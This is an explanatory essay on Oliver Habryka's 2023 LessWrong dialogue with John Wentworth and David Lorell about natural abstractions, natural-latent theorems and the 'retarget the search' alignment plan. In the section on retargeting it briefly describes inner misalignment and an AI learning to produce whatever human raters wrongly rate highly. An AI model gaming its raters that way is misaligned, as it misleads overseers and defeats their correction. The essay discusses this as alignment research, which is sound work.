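# Oliver Habryka's 2023 dialogue with John Wentworth and David Lorell on natural abstractions

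## What the dialogue was and what Habryka wanted to know

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. This is difficult partly because people care about things like trees, cars and other people, and an AI can only look after them if something inside it corresponds to them. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has spent several years working on the mathematics of when two minds must share a concept. In October 2023, Oliver Habryka questioned Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell about this work in a written dialogue, *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda*, on LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers publish much of their theoretical work. Habryka was evaluating Wentworth's application for a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF).

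### The participants and the grant

Wentworth came to the subject from biology and finance. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview with the researcher Daniel Filan, he began with the bacterium *E. coli*. Biologists describe it as gathering information about its surroundings and acting on it, but their models are large systems of chemical dynamics in which nobody can point to the goal or the picture of the world. Neural networks pose the same difficulty. Wentworth wanted to get from the low-level description to the concepts, and decided he first needed a general theory of abstraction. Lorell worked on that theory with him. At the start of the dialogue, Lorell planned mostly to observe, suggesting edits and stepping in if the other two missed something important.

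Habryka ran Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, and helped manage the LTFF. The fund began in 2017, when few others paid for AI safety research, and made many small grants to individuals. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the 2026 announcement that ended it, the fund relied largely on grantmakers who spent most of their time doing research or running organisations. A manager's own understanding of a project therefore mattered a good deal.

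The Long-Term Future Fund had backed Wentworth before. Its *May 2021* (2021) report announced $35,000 for him to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, one of 27 grants worth about $1.65 million in total. Four of the fund's six managers gave the proposal the highest possible score. Money was tighter in 2023, when the outgoing chair, Asya Bergal, wrote that the fund had put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that met its bar for funding.

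The LTFF already published detailed reports on grants it had made, but questioning an applicant in public before a decision was more unusual. Habryka said he did it because he had been trying to get people to hold dialogues on LessWrong, and because other readers could learn from the answers. He also liked much of Wentworth's earlier work, but Wentworth had written little about his current central direction. One reader objected in the comments that researchers who must justify themselves to funders will drift towards ideas that are easy to explain, and that proven researchers should be free to follow their own judgment. That is a fair worry about funding in general, but it is less helpful when the funder cannot yet describe a new line of work, as Habryka could not. The dialogue stopped without a decision on the grant.

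### Two image generators

When Wentworth and Lorell presented their theorem, they used a pair of image generators that work differently inside but produce pictures with the same statistics. If the programs generated faces, for example, a million pictures from each would have the same share of smiles, the same spread of hair colours and the same kinds of lighting.

The pixels are the *observables*, the parts of the world or of a data set that a model makes predictions about. Suppose the first program stores a number for the direction of the light. No pixel contains that number, but it helps explain why one cheek is bright and the opposite ear is dark. Such a quantity is called a *latent variable*, or latent. It is part of the model and helps explain the observables, but nobody observes it directly. The second program might have no number for direction and instead store one brightness level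 for the left half of the face and another for the right. The two programs then have different *ontologies*, meaning different sets of concepts for dividing up the world. Their pictures agree, but does that imply anything about how the direction number in one relates to the brightness levels in the other?

Wentworth and Lorell treat ordinary concepts as latents too, even concepts of things in plain view, such as a ball. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an introduction to their approach, explains this with the example of a toddler who receives a stream of colours, shapes and pressures and infers from it that there is a ball. The general concept of a ball, a thing that is roughly round and flies as a unit when thrown, is even further removed from what she sees. Wentworth and Lorell assume that a probabilistic model describes the behaviour of a brain or network well, and better as the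 mind becomes more capable, but not that the brain or network stores tables of probabilities.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that many different minds learning from the same environment come to use roughly the same concepts. Wentworth developed it in a run of LessWrong posts. The forum's index page, LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, lists a toy model from December 2019, then "What is Abstraction?" in June 2020 and "Alignment By Default" that August. The usual statement of the hypothesis comes from Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the project that the LTFF's $35,000 paid for. He divided it into three claims:

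- *Abstractability.* For most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that matters far away from the system.
- *Human-compatibility.* These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence.* A wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

A gear illustrates the first claim. It consists of a huge number of moving atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only its angle of rotation. Wentworth's explanation is that noise and chaos destroy most detail as it spreads outward. If balls bounce without friction in a closed box, any uncertainty about where they started grows until nobody can say where they are. Only their number, their total energy and the volume of the box can still be known, because these stay fixed. Something similar holds in the generated faces, where the direction of the light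 affects the whole picture but the exact texture of one curl of hair has no bearing on the opposite corner.

By 2022 Wentworth had theorems for this part. One, the "telephone theorem", which he described in an interview with AXRP, applies to worlds in which things directly affect only their neighbours. In such worlds, the only information that still matters at a great distance is information that survives each step almost perfectly. Wentworth said in the same interview that his mathematics did not yet address which agents would use these abstractions, so it did not cover the claim that different minds converge on them. In *The Pragmascope Idea*, an August 2022 post about an instrument for detecting abstractions, he wrote that a broad class of minds converge on *subsets* of the available summaries, which allows two minds to share some concepts and not others.

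Wentworth's main informal argument for convergence was about how fast children learn words. An image of *n* bits can take 2^n forms. A rule for telling apples from everything else gives a yes or a no for each form, so there are 2^(2^n) possible rules, and a learner with no prior preference among them would need about 2^n labelled examples to settle on one. Wentworth took *n* to be about a million, yet babies need only one or two examples. They must therefore start with a short list of things a word could plausibly mean, and natural abstractions would explain where the list comes from.

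The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show where the list comes from. Babies have much the same brains, so the shared leaning could come from the brain as easily as from the world. Machines of different designs make a better test. In *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2024), Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues later ran one that comes close to the example of the two generators. They took five image generators trained on the same celebrity photographs. The designs differed greatly, and the internal codes ranged from 512 to 12,288 numbers per picture. The researchers encoded a face with one model, passed the code through a simple linear map they had fitted, and used a second model to turn the result back into a picture.

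This worked well with two of the encoders, and the faces came out recognisably similar. Attributes related to gender carried across most reliably. Two other encoders did barely better than one that assigned each picture an arbitrary code. One failed because it throws away much of the picture, and the other because its "code" is only the picture with heavy noise added, which hardly counts as a learned concept. The experiment still supports less than the full hypothesis, because concepts carried over between models that had organised their codes well, and all the models were trained on the same kind of photograph.

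Readers had raised a different objection years earlier in the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. One pointed out that abstractions differ between languages, cultures and even neighbouring academic fields, although people's brains are nearly identical. The commenter proposed separating a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that good short summaries exist, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", that only one good set exists, and noted that alignment becomes much easier only if the second is true. Another thought the natural abstraction hypothesis more plausible for trees than for justice, since ideas of justice probably depend on the accidents of human evolution.

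Wentworth conceded that people on a tropical island may never form the concept of snow. But he claimed that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, with gaps between them, so if two people both have an intuitive notion of snow, their notions cannot differ only slightly, and there is no doubt which concept they share. This reply works better for snow than for justice. An AI that has learned about the physical world has less reason to arrive at a concept that depends heavily on human instincts, and many of the things people would want an aligned AI to respect may be of that kind.

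### Habryka's opening reading

Habryka began with what he called his "strawman" of the agenda, which was that Wentworth, like everyone else, was working on identifying and manipulating ontologies. He was thinking of the research of Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center; the AI company Anthropic's work on interpreting and steering neural networks; and some of the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with a long history in alignment theory. Habryka thought all of them wanted to map the concepts an AI uses onto human ones, and to be able to say, at least roughly, what reasoning led an AI to a conclusion.

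He also named a problem that kept coming up in this work, combining ontologies. For example, one sound argument about the generated faces might be framed in terms of the direction of the light, and another sound argument in terms of the brightness of each half. Drawing a joint conclusion requires working out how the two sets of terms relate, and there is no general method for doing that. Habryka thought this problem was central to Christiano's "heuristic arguments", an attempt to make informal reasoning about the behaviour of neural networks precise, and to "Cartesian frames", a formalism from MIRI for the different ways of dividing an agent from its environment.

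This reading gives a funder two reasons to hesitate. If the agenda has the same aim as the work of larger and better-funded groups, a grant to two more people may add little. The aim may also be unachievable. Habryka did not have the sense that anyone was making much progress. His running joke about heuristic arguments was that one must "formalize all of epistemology" before aligning an AI. He thought this was a fine goal but did not expect anybody to reach it within a few years. Others had doubts about Wentworth's work in particular. Seven months earlier, Chan, Lang and Jenner's *Natural Abstractions* (2023) had set out the agenda's claims, supplied formal proofs for several of its results, and criticised its progress, relevance to alignment and methods.

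Habryka was not sure that his reading was right, and on one point it probably was not. Researchers who interpret neural networks usually look for concepts in a particular network. Wentworth started from the environment and asked which concepts any good model of it would have to contain, because the answer would also apply to networks that nobody has built yet. A reader of *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda* noticed the same difference and criticised Wentworth's approach for it. The reader wrote that interpretability teams had found recognisable concepts such as "Arabic" inside working language models, while Wentworth's results were limited to random variables and causal diagrams. The agenda therefore shared a goal with the work Habryka had listed, but its approach was more general and much less tested.

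Wentworth and Lorell answered the opening with their main result of the past few months, a theorem about how the latents of two models relate when the models agree on the observables. The conversation then turned to three questions. Habryka first wanted to know what the two researchers had actually shown, and he soon remarked that a program could match another on every observable and still be a giant lookup table, with no latents to compare. His objection raises the question of whether training tends to produce latents at all. Wentworth calls results about the internal structure that training or evolution tends to produce "selection theorems", though the term does not appear in the dialogue. Habryka then wanted to know how a theorem like the one they had presented would help to align an AI. Finally, he wanted to know how Wentworth and Lorell would find out if they were wrong. This mattered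 for the application because Wentworth was asking for money partly to test his ideas by building products.

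## The theorem Wentworth and Lorell presented, and Habryka's tests of it

The theorem compares two probabilistic models that make the same predictions about the observables, written *X*, but use different latents to do it. Suppose that *X* divides into parts, such as separate patches of a face, and that one of the models has a latent Λ (the Greek capital lambda) that meets two conditions:

- *Mediation.* For anyone who knows Λ, one part of *X* gives no further information about the others.
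- *Redundancy.* Anyone who is missing one part of *X*, whichever it is, can still work out Λ precisely from the rest.

Wentworth and Lorell call such a quantity a *natural latent*. The theorem relates it to Λ′, a latent in the second model. If Λ′ mediates between the parts, then Λ′ determines Λ, so anyone who knows Λ′ can work out Λ. If Λ′ is redundant across the parts, then Λ determines Λ′.

In *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda*, these two results appear as Λ → Λ′ → *X* and Λ′ → Λ → *X*. The arrows come from Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how the variables in a model depend on one another. Λ → Λ′ → *X* means that *X* and Λ are independent given Λ′. Together with redundancy, this implies that Λ′ determines Λ, though independence alone would not. By redundancy, *X* is enough to work out Λ, so if *X* adds no information about Λ once Λ′ is known, Λ′ must already determine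 Λ.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example was the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. A thermometer in any small region gives nearly the same reading, so temperature is redundant. It also mediates, because given the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one corner provide almost no information about those in the opposite corner. A second model might track pressure and density instead of temperature. If these two numbers make distant regions independent, the theorem implies that they determine the temperature, and in an ideal gas they do, because temperature is proportional to pressure divided by density. Conversely, a model might record only whether the gas is hot enough to burn a hand. This can be determined from any region, so the theorem correctly implies that it is a function of temperature.

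The same reasoning applies to the two face generators. If the direction of the light is a natural latent over distant patches of the face, and the second generator's two brightness levels make those patches independent, then the brightness levels determine the direction.

Habryka checked that the result was conditional, meaning that it does not guarantee that the second model has a suitable latent. This was the point of his lookup table. He also kept trying to restate the theorem in terms of reasons: if two people correctly believe the same thing, one because of A and the other because of B, something must follow about how A relates to B. He saw that this does not imply in general that A and B can each be calculated from the other. The theorem usually gives a one-way relation, and the two latents carry the same information only if both are natural.

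Habryka found redundancy harder to picture than mediation, and asked for realistic cases. Wentworth and Lorell pointed out that a few members of a species give a good estimate of its typical genome, body shape and growth, and that a few 2009 Toyota Corollas reveal a great deal about the others. Nobody has to know the values for the conditions to hold. For example, a species' genome can meet them within a biologist's model before anyone has sequenced it.

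### Why the theorem holds

Habryka asked for a rough outline of the proof but decided that the conversation should move on to higher-level questions first, and it never came back. With two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, the exact case takes only a few lines. Suppose that Λ′ is redundant, so that it can be calculated from either part:

Λ′ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

Suppose also that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ. Then *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are also independent given Λ. Both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. Let *p* be the probability, given Λ, that Λ′ has some particular value. The probability that both calculations give this value is *p*, because they always agree, and also *p*², because they are independent. So *p* = *p*², which means *p* is 0 or 1. Every value of Λ′ is therefore either impossible or certain given Λ, so Λ determines Λ′. Swapping the two latents proves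 the other half of the theorem.

In principle, the argument also gives a recipe for translation, which is to fix Λ in the first model, generate one part of the observables, and apply *f*₁ to that part. This works only if the two models agree on *X*, because *f*₁ and *f*₂ give matching answers on the second model's data, and the proof uses that match in the first model.

### Approximation

Real observables rarely meet the conditions exactly. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, a June 2026 post linking natural latents to older information theory, gives an example in which a small change makes them fail. Two people each hold a copy of the same random bit, and that bit is an exact natural latent over the copies. If there is a 1 percent chance that a fresh random bit has replaced one copy, the two copies still share 0.955 bits of information. But the two people can no longer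 each calculate an informative value from their own copy and be certain that the values match, so no exact natural latent remains.

The theorem is therefore useful only if it tolerates error. Habryka was puzzled that it could, but accepted this for the time being. The clearest later statement comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. They measure error in bits of entropy, a measure of uncertainty on which the result of a fair coin flip counts as one bit. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one part of *X*. The mediation error measures how far the parts are from being independent given the other latent. The uncertainty about the redundant latent that remains for someone who knows the mediating one is then at most

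mediation error + 2 × redundancy error.

Their worked example is a coin with an unknown bias, equally likely to be anything from always tails to always heads. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is effectively the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates between the two batches exactly, so the mediation error is zero. The median is almost redundant, because the same side nearly always comes up more often in both batches. The medians are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a prior probability of about 0.06. In that range, each side has a close to even chance of being the median. The full calculation gives a redundancy error of 0.058 bits, so the bias determines Carol's median to within about 0.12 bits. The bound can be halved, because the first batch determines its own median exactly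 and only the second batch contributes error.

The median is a crude summary, though, and the bias itself works less well as a shared concept. Wentworth and Lorell give the bias of a die as an intuitive example of an approximate natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a July 2026 post, calculates how much someone who has seen the first batch learns about the bias from the second. The second batch doubles the data and so halves the variance of the estimate, which adds about half a bit of information regardless of batch length. Longer batches never remove this error, but each one reveals more about the bias, so half a bit becomes a smaller share of the total.

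### Why only natural latents carry the guarantee

The 2025 paper also proves a converse. Suppose Alice has a latent that mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, and wants to be sure that it is a function of Bob's latent, whatever mediating latent Bob uses. Bob might use *X*₁ itself, which mediates trivially because someone who already knows *X*₁ can learn nothing more about it from *X*₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of *X*₁. Bob might instead use *X*₂, so her latent must also be a function of *X*₂, which makes it redundant and therefore natural. In the gas example, Bob would memorise every molecule in the left half of the container, and Alice could still work out the temperature from what he memorised.

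The assumption that Alice's latent mediates is essential. Without it, her latent could be a constant, which is a function of everything and contains no information.

For alignment, the converse limits what one can guarantee about an unknown mind. But its proof relies on Bob being free to use an extremely wasteful latent, such as half of the raw data, which a person or a trained network with limited memory probably would not use. Two such minds might also share concepts that are not natural latents, though this theorem could not guarantee it.

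### The two adding programs

Habryka first tested the theorem on two programs that add numbers between about 1 and 100. One stores them as integers and the other in floating point, as a fraction multiplied by a power of two. He supposed that the theorem should let him use the floating-point form of a number inside the integer program in some way other than converting it, but he could not see how.

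Wentworth and Lorell replied that one must first find something that mediates between parts of the observables, or something that several parts reveal. They suggested the carry. In 27 + 35 = 62, one part could be the ones digits (7, 5 and 2) and the other the tens digits (2, 3 and 6). The carry of 1 can be worked out from the ones digits alone, since 7 + 5 = 12, or from the tens digits alone, since 6 − 2 − 3 = 1. If the inputs are random two-digit numbers, the carry also mediates between the two parts, because the ones digits affect the tens digits only through it.

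The floating-point program may store 62 as 1.9375 × 2⁵, with no decimal columns and no carry, but the theorem still applies to it. If the program calculates any quantity that can be determined from either set of digits alone, that quantity is a function of the carry. Since the carry is only a yes or a no, the quantity can have at most two values. Wentworth and Lorell conceded that the example had no interesting shared quantity, because its observables were "already compressed". The six digits have almost nothing in common, unlike the thousands of pixels in a photograph, which all depend on the direction of the light. The example shows how to apply the theorem but gives no reason to think the theorem is useful.

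### The oak trees

The oak trees were a harder test. In a modern model, a small sample of oaks is enough to estimate the consensus genome, the sequence typical of the species. In a medieval model, oaks resemble one another because of a mysterious essence of oak-ness, and individual oaks are approximately independent given that essence. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that the essence implicitly includes the consensus genome. The genome is a function of the essence in any joint model that keeps both concepts' original relations to the trees.

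Habryka then asked them to imagine someone carving a social security number into two oaks. Anyone who leaves out one tree can still read the number on another, so the genome with the number appended passes the leave-one-out test for redundancy. But it would be absurd to conclude that the medieval essence of oak-ness includes a social security number.

The carved trees do not contradict the exact theorem, because the essence no longer meets the theorem's other condition. The two trees share a number made of nine random digits, which carries about 30 bits. The essence does not explain these bits, so the trees are not independent given the essence. A medieval thinker whose model predicted the same trees, carvings included, would need some other latent to account for the match. Habryka guessed at an explanation of this kind but could not make the details work.

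The exact theorem is of little use, however, if two carved trees can stop it from applying to a whole species. Wentworth and Lorell first replied that one could demand stronger redundancy, so that the latent must be recoverable even after many trees are removed, rather than just one. The genome meets this condition, but the carved number does not. Their other reply was to require mediation only between *most* parts of the observables. One can then set the carved trees aside, find others that are independent given the essence, and apply the theorem to those. They imagined that the theorem would generally be used this way, by searching a model for parts of the world over which natural latents exist.

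The 2025 paper uses the strongest form of redundancy, in which each part alone must determine the latent. A single uncarved oak therefore rules out the number. Another reason for this choice, according to a reply in the comments on *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier write-up of the theorem, is that it makes the error bounds much tighter. But each tree has its own variants, so one oak does not give the whole consensus genome, and the trees have to be grouped. If there are only two groups and each contains one carved tree, either group reveals the number, so it counts as redundant again. A third group with no carved tree would exclude it. What counts as a natural latent therefore depends on how someone divides the world into parts, and the theorem assumes that the two minds already share a division.

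Wentworth and Lorell found the opposite case more interesting, where someone carves the number into enough of all the oaks that will ever exist. The number would then become part of the concept of an oak. People can change which concepts are natural by changing their environment, which is how the concept of a 2009 Corolla came to exist.

### Models that almost agree

These examples all assume that the two models make exactly the same predictions. People and an advanced AI would not, because the AI would presumably predict many things better. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) showed that two models' natural latents may not even nearly match when the models nearly agree on the observables.

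Their counterexample is a channel that takes a message of a million random bits and outputs another million. One agent is almost certain that the channel works and the output copies the input, while the other is almost certain that it is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agents, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ, is only about 50 bits, which is roughly the evidence it would take to move either agent to the other's view. The first agent's natural latent is the whole message, while the second agent's is empty because it sees nothing in common between input and output. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, yet they differ by a million bits.

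Several readers of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that this was a defect. One compared the situation to a short paper reporting an experiment that settles a dispute between two theories of the brain. Such a paper contains little information, but it ought to change how researchers divide up the subject. Another suggested that a sensible agent would keep two separate models of the channel and weigh them against each other, rather than look for one concept to cover both. These defences of the two agents are reasonable, but they do not restore the guarantee, because someone who knows only that two models are 50 bits apart still cannot tell whether their concepts match.

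Wentworth and Lorell considered using a different measure of closeness, or basing the theory on a single true distribution that both agents try to learn. They made the most progress by choosing the latent more carefully. Their construction redraws each part of *X* at random, using the other parts as a guide, and takes the redrawn parts as the latent. In the channel example, the two agents still disagree about which values this latent is likely to have, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the messages. A month later they proved a general bound for this construction. They called it mediocre because it gets worse as the number of parts grows, though it would be adequate for latents over a few parts at a time. That August, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution…* presented another theorem, about latents that stay natural when the weights in a mixture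 change. The full message and the empty latent don't qualify, because both fail badly if the channel is equally likely to be working or broken.

The general problem was still open when the 2025 paper appeared. A commenter on the forum version of *Natural Latents* said a solution would be valuable because it would show that if a superintelligence were only slightly better than people at predicting some part of the world, its concepts for that part would have to map approximately onto human ones. In the discussion, the authors acknowledged that the theorems are not always robust when agreement is only approximate, and expected the same problem if an AI started out in agreement with people and then learned more. They pointed to another version of the theorem as a partial workaround.

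That version, in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. Two idealised reasoners each look for the shortest description of a set of data, and separate what the items have in common from what is peculiar to each item. If both find a natural latent in this sense, a short program can convert either latent into the other. This version does not compare predictive distributions, so tiny differences between distributions cannot affect the result. But both reasoners must see the same data and measure length in the same programming language, and the post calls the shared data its "most egregious simplification". People and AI systems learn from different data, so this version does not yet cover the case that matters for alignment.

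## How the theorem is meant to help align AI

After the examples, Habryka asked for a very short summary of how this research helps with "AI not killing everyone". His own guess was that people need to know when an AI will develop the same abstractions they have, because they could then find those abstractions inside it and use them to steer it away from catastrophe. Wentworth and Lorell agreed and gave their version in steps:

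1. The theorem gives reasons to expect that certain latents will match across different minds.
2. Researchers look for such latents in neural networks and check how well they match human concepts.
3. When a more powerful AI arrives, researchers carry the concepts over to it. This works only if the new AI still has latents that meet one or both of the theorem's conditions, which they can in principle check.
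4. They use these concepts as building blocks for more complex ones.
5. They build their alignment methods from the same blocks, so the methods should keep working on later AI.

*The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth's December 2023 statement of his strategy, illustrates why the third step matters. Someone who plants a tree wants the actual tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. But "the tree" is a latent in that person's model of the world. To give an AI the same goal, someone must find the matching latent in the AI's model, and find it again after the AI learns to describe the world in different terms.

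A reader of *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda* applied the idea to a language model that plays chess in text notation. The model presumably represents the board in some complicated way, while an ordinary chess program uses a simple grid. The reader hoped to find a map between the two, use it to predict the model's moves, and perhaps change them. This example does not clearly meet the theorem's conditions, which the reader thought were fairly lax. If the players consider only the current position, that position mediates between the earlier and later moves. But the later moves reveal only part of the position, so the position is not redundant across the earlier and later moves.

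### Retargeting the search

Habryka wondered if the idea was to get a weak AI to do things for reasons that people roughly understand and like, and then make a powerful AI act for roughly the same reasons. Wentworth said this was a possible use, but he typically pictured decoding enough of the AI's internal language to state a goal in it, then pointing the AI's internal search process at that goal. Matching concepts would help with the decoding, and later with passing the same goal to a successor. Unlike Habryka's version, this approach doesn't need a weak AI that already acts for good reasons, because people write in the goal themselves.

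He had described this strategy in an earlier post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the name "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the AI contains a general-purpose search process, which can look for ways to achieve many different goals. With good enough tools for reading the network, people would find the search process and the AI's concept of what they want, then rewire the search process to aim at that concept.

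The main attraction is that this would remove the "inner alignment" problem, in which training gives an AI a different goal from the one its developers intended. The usual alternative is to reward good behaviour and fix problems as they appear, which Wentworth thought had roughly a 10 percent chance of working. He expected the AI to learn human-like concepts. But human raters make systematic errors, and an AI that learns to predict their ratings perfectly will also learn to produce whatever they wrongly rate highly.

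Even with retargeting, people would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth did not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where aiming at almost the right target could be fatal. He also expected that developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a partly formed search could pursue something else. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in an AI's internal language than "human values".

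Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that advanced AI would contain a search process of this kind. He argued that search takes a lot of computation, so a capable system might consider only ten plans, or a million, and most of its intelligence would lie in how it came up with them. Changing the final choice would then achieve little. Another commenter cited the chess program Stockfish, whose search relies on shortcuts for judging who is likely to win. Someone who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible could not use those shortcuts.

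Wentworth replied that a general problem-solver can generate its own shortcuts. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide wherever the exit is. He also pointed to the variety of tasks one person at LessWrong had handled, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. A mind that solves problems by breaking them into smaller ones must constantly redirect its search, and Wentworth wanted to change only the outermost goal. Shah accepted that an AI could be built this way, but still expected real systems to depend more on skills specific to their training.

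### The lookup table and selection theorems

None of these steps can begin if the AI has no suitable latents, as Habryka pointed out with his lookup table example. Wentworth and Lorell agreed, but said they had some reasons to expect "mediation-heavy models" to be instrumentally convergent, meaning useful for a wide range of goals. They called this "a separate story".

A literal table is easy to rule out in most cases. A table of every possible black-and-white picture of ten pixels by ten would need about 10³⁰ entries, so a system with limited memory must use something more compact. It is much harder to show that the compact version contains anything like human concepts.

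Selection theorems are an attempt to show this. Wentworth set out the research programme in *Selection Theorems* in 2021. Such a theorem might show that the agents a process favours must have a model of the world, or show what form their goals must take.

One of Wentworth's examples began as a repair to an older result. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had claimed that anything that controls a system well (a "good regulator") must be a model of that system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks "with apparently no model in sight". Wentworth argued in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that Conant and Ashby had proved only something about how the simplest optimal regulators behave. Their definition of a model was so loose that a regulator that just copied the system's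 state would count as one.

In Wentworth's version, information arrives in two stages, and the regulator must choose what to remember before it knows what task it will face. Suppose a gambler watches ten flips of a coin with an unknown bias and writes a note. Later, someone offers her a bet on the next flip at odds she could not have foreseen, and she has only the note to go by. How much must the note contain?

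There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten flips. Their order does not matter, so any two sequences with the same number of heads lead to the same decision at any odds, and the shortest adequate note will not distinguish them. If the numbers of heads differ, so do her estimates of the bias, and at some odds she should take the bet under one estimate but not the other, so the note must distinguish those sequences. It therefore needs exactly 11 versions, one for each possible number of heads. If she knew the odds in advance, a yes or a no would be enough.

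The general theorem has the same structure. The regulator's memory must correspond one to one with the probabilities that the early data imply about the state of the world. This requires the regulator to make optimal decisions, receive information in stages, store as little as possible, and face a wide enough variety of later tasks.

This gives a reason to expect models of the world, but it does not close the gap Habryka identified. The gambler can write her 11 versions in any code. The theorem determines what information the memory holds but not how it is arranged, so it does not imply that the memory has separate parts that work as latents. Real networks also make mistakes and store more than they need.

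More recent theorems do not require perfect decisions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that goals made up of two subgoals are enough. But the method recovers the model from the actions an agent chooses for different goals. A giant table of the same actions would give the same result, so these theorems do not rule out Habryka's table either.

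### Singular learning theory and the "grand theorem"

*The Plan − 2023 Version* divides the work into two halves. The first, which includes natural latents, concerns which structures in the environment are natural abstractions. The second concerns which structures inside a trained system are its natural units of representation. By December 2023, Wentworth thought other researchers were already on the right track with the second half, and that singular learning theory probably had the right picture of it. Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of how the geometry of a network's possible parameter settings affects what the network learns.

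Wentworth thought researchers who study networks often choose the units themselves. They may decide, for instance, that each neuron represents a concept, and then find neurons that respond to several unrelated things. He took this as a sign that the researchers had chosen the wrong units, though many people take it to mean that networks are hopelessly complicated.

Wentworth hoped for a "grand theorem" joining the half about the environment to the half about minds. It would show that certain structures in a system under selection pressure tend to end up "syncing up" with natural abstractions in the system's environment. Researchers could then identify structures in a human brain and in a neural network that correspond to the same thing in the world, and translate between them. That would provide most of what is needed for retargeting, if the AI also has a search process to redirect. But in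 *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth still called the half about minds "much more wide open" than the half about the environment.

A commenter on that update doubted that singular learning theory, in its basic form, describes how real minds learn. It models an ideal learner that considers every possible setting of the network, whereas ordinary training makes small adjustments to a single setting. The commenter estimated, without working it out rigorously, that if a solution had 1,000 parts and was useless until all were in place, training would need a number of steps exponential in 1,000. If each part helped a little and the largest indivisible piece had 50 parts, the number of steps would be exponential only in 50. If this is right, what a network learns depends partly on which concepts it can acquire gradually, not just on which would be best once learned.

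### Evidence that networks share concepts

Experiments can test for convergence without a theorem. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. To test this, they took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten others that an image model represented most similarly. They did the same for each caption with a language model, then counted how many of the ten images and ten captions matched. More capable language models had more matches with the image model.

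Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with many more images and captions. With 1,024 pairs, the average overlap was 13.5 percent, or between one and two neighbours out of ten. With 15 million, it was 0.8 percent. This is still well above chance, but the fall suggests that the models' neighbours often matched in the small test because nothing closer was available. With millions of alternatives, an image model's nearest neighbour for a picture of a car may be another car in the same pose, while a language model's is a caption about the same model of car.

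The overlap stayed stable when the researchers counted 1 percent of the collection as neighbours instead of ten items. They concluded that image and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. The trend towards more overlap in stronger language models also levelled off in recent ones.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different problem. Many similarity scores rise with the size of the networks, even if the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks use more numbers to represent each item, which leaves more room for accidental correlations. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best-matching pair. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs.

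To correct for this, the three researchers shuffled the pairs so that images no longer went with their own captions, and measured the scores again. They then counted only similarity above the shuffled scores. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Different models still tended to place the same items near one another, but not at similar distances.

Koepke and colleagues think this surviving agreement is also about broad categories, because ten neighbours out of about a thousand is a coarse test. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the scores that survived differ from those that did not in what they compare, as well as in scale. So the contrast does not simply show that networks agree locally and disagree globally.

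These results count more against the Platonic hypothesis than against Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. The theorem compares models of the same observables, and a caption may leave out the car's pose. When Koepke and colleagues compared models trained on the same kind of data, the overlap did not collapse as the collection grew. They also cite a 2025 finding by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues that agreement between models varies with how much information their two kinds of data share. These experiments did not test for natural latents directly, because they measured similarity rather than mediation or redundancy.

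Shared data could also explain much of the agreement between networks. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose subjects that interested them, so two networks could learn the same concepts either because those concepts are natural or because both networks learned from human choices. The difference may not matter much for an AI trained mostly on human data, but it would for one that learned mainly from simulations or its own experience. The third step of Wentworth and Lorell's plan depends on concepts carrying over to future systems that may learn this way.

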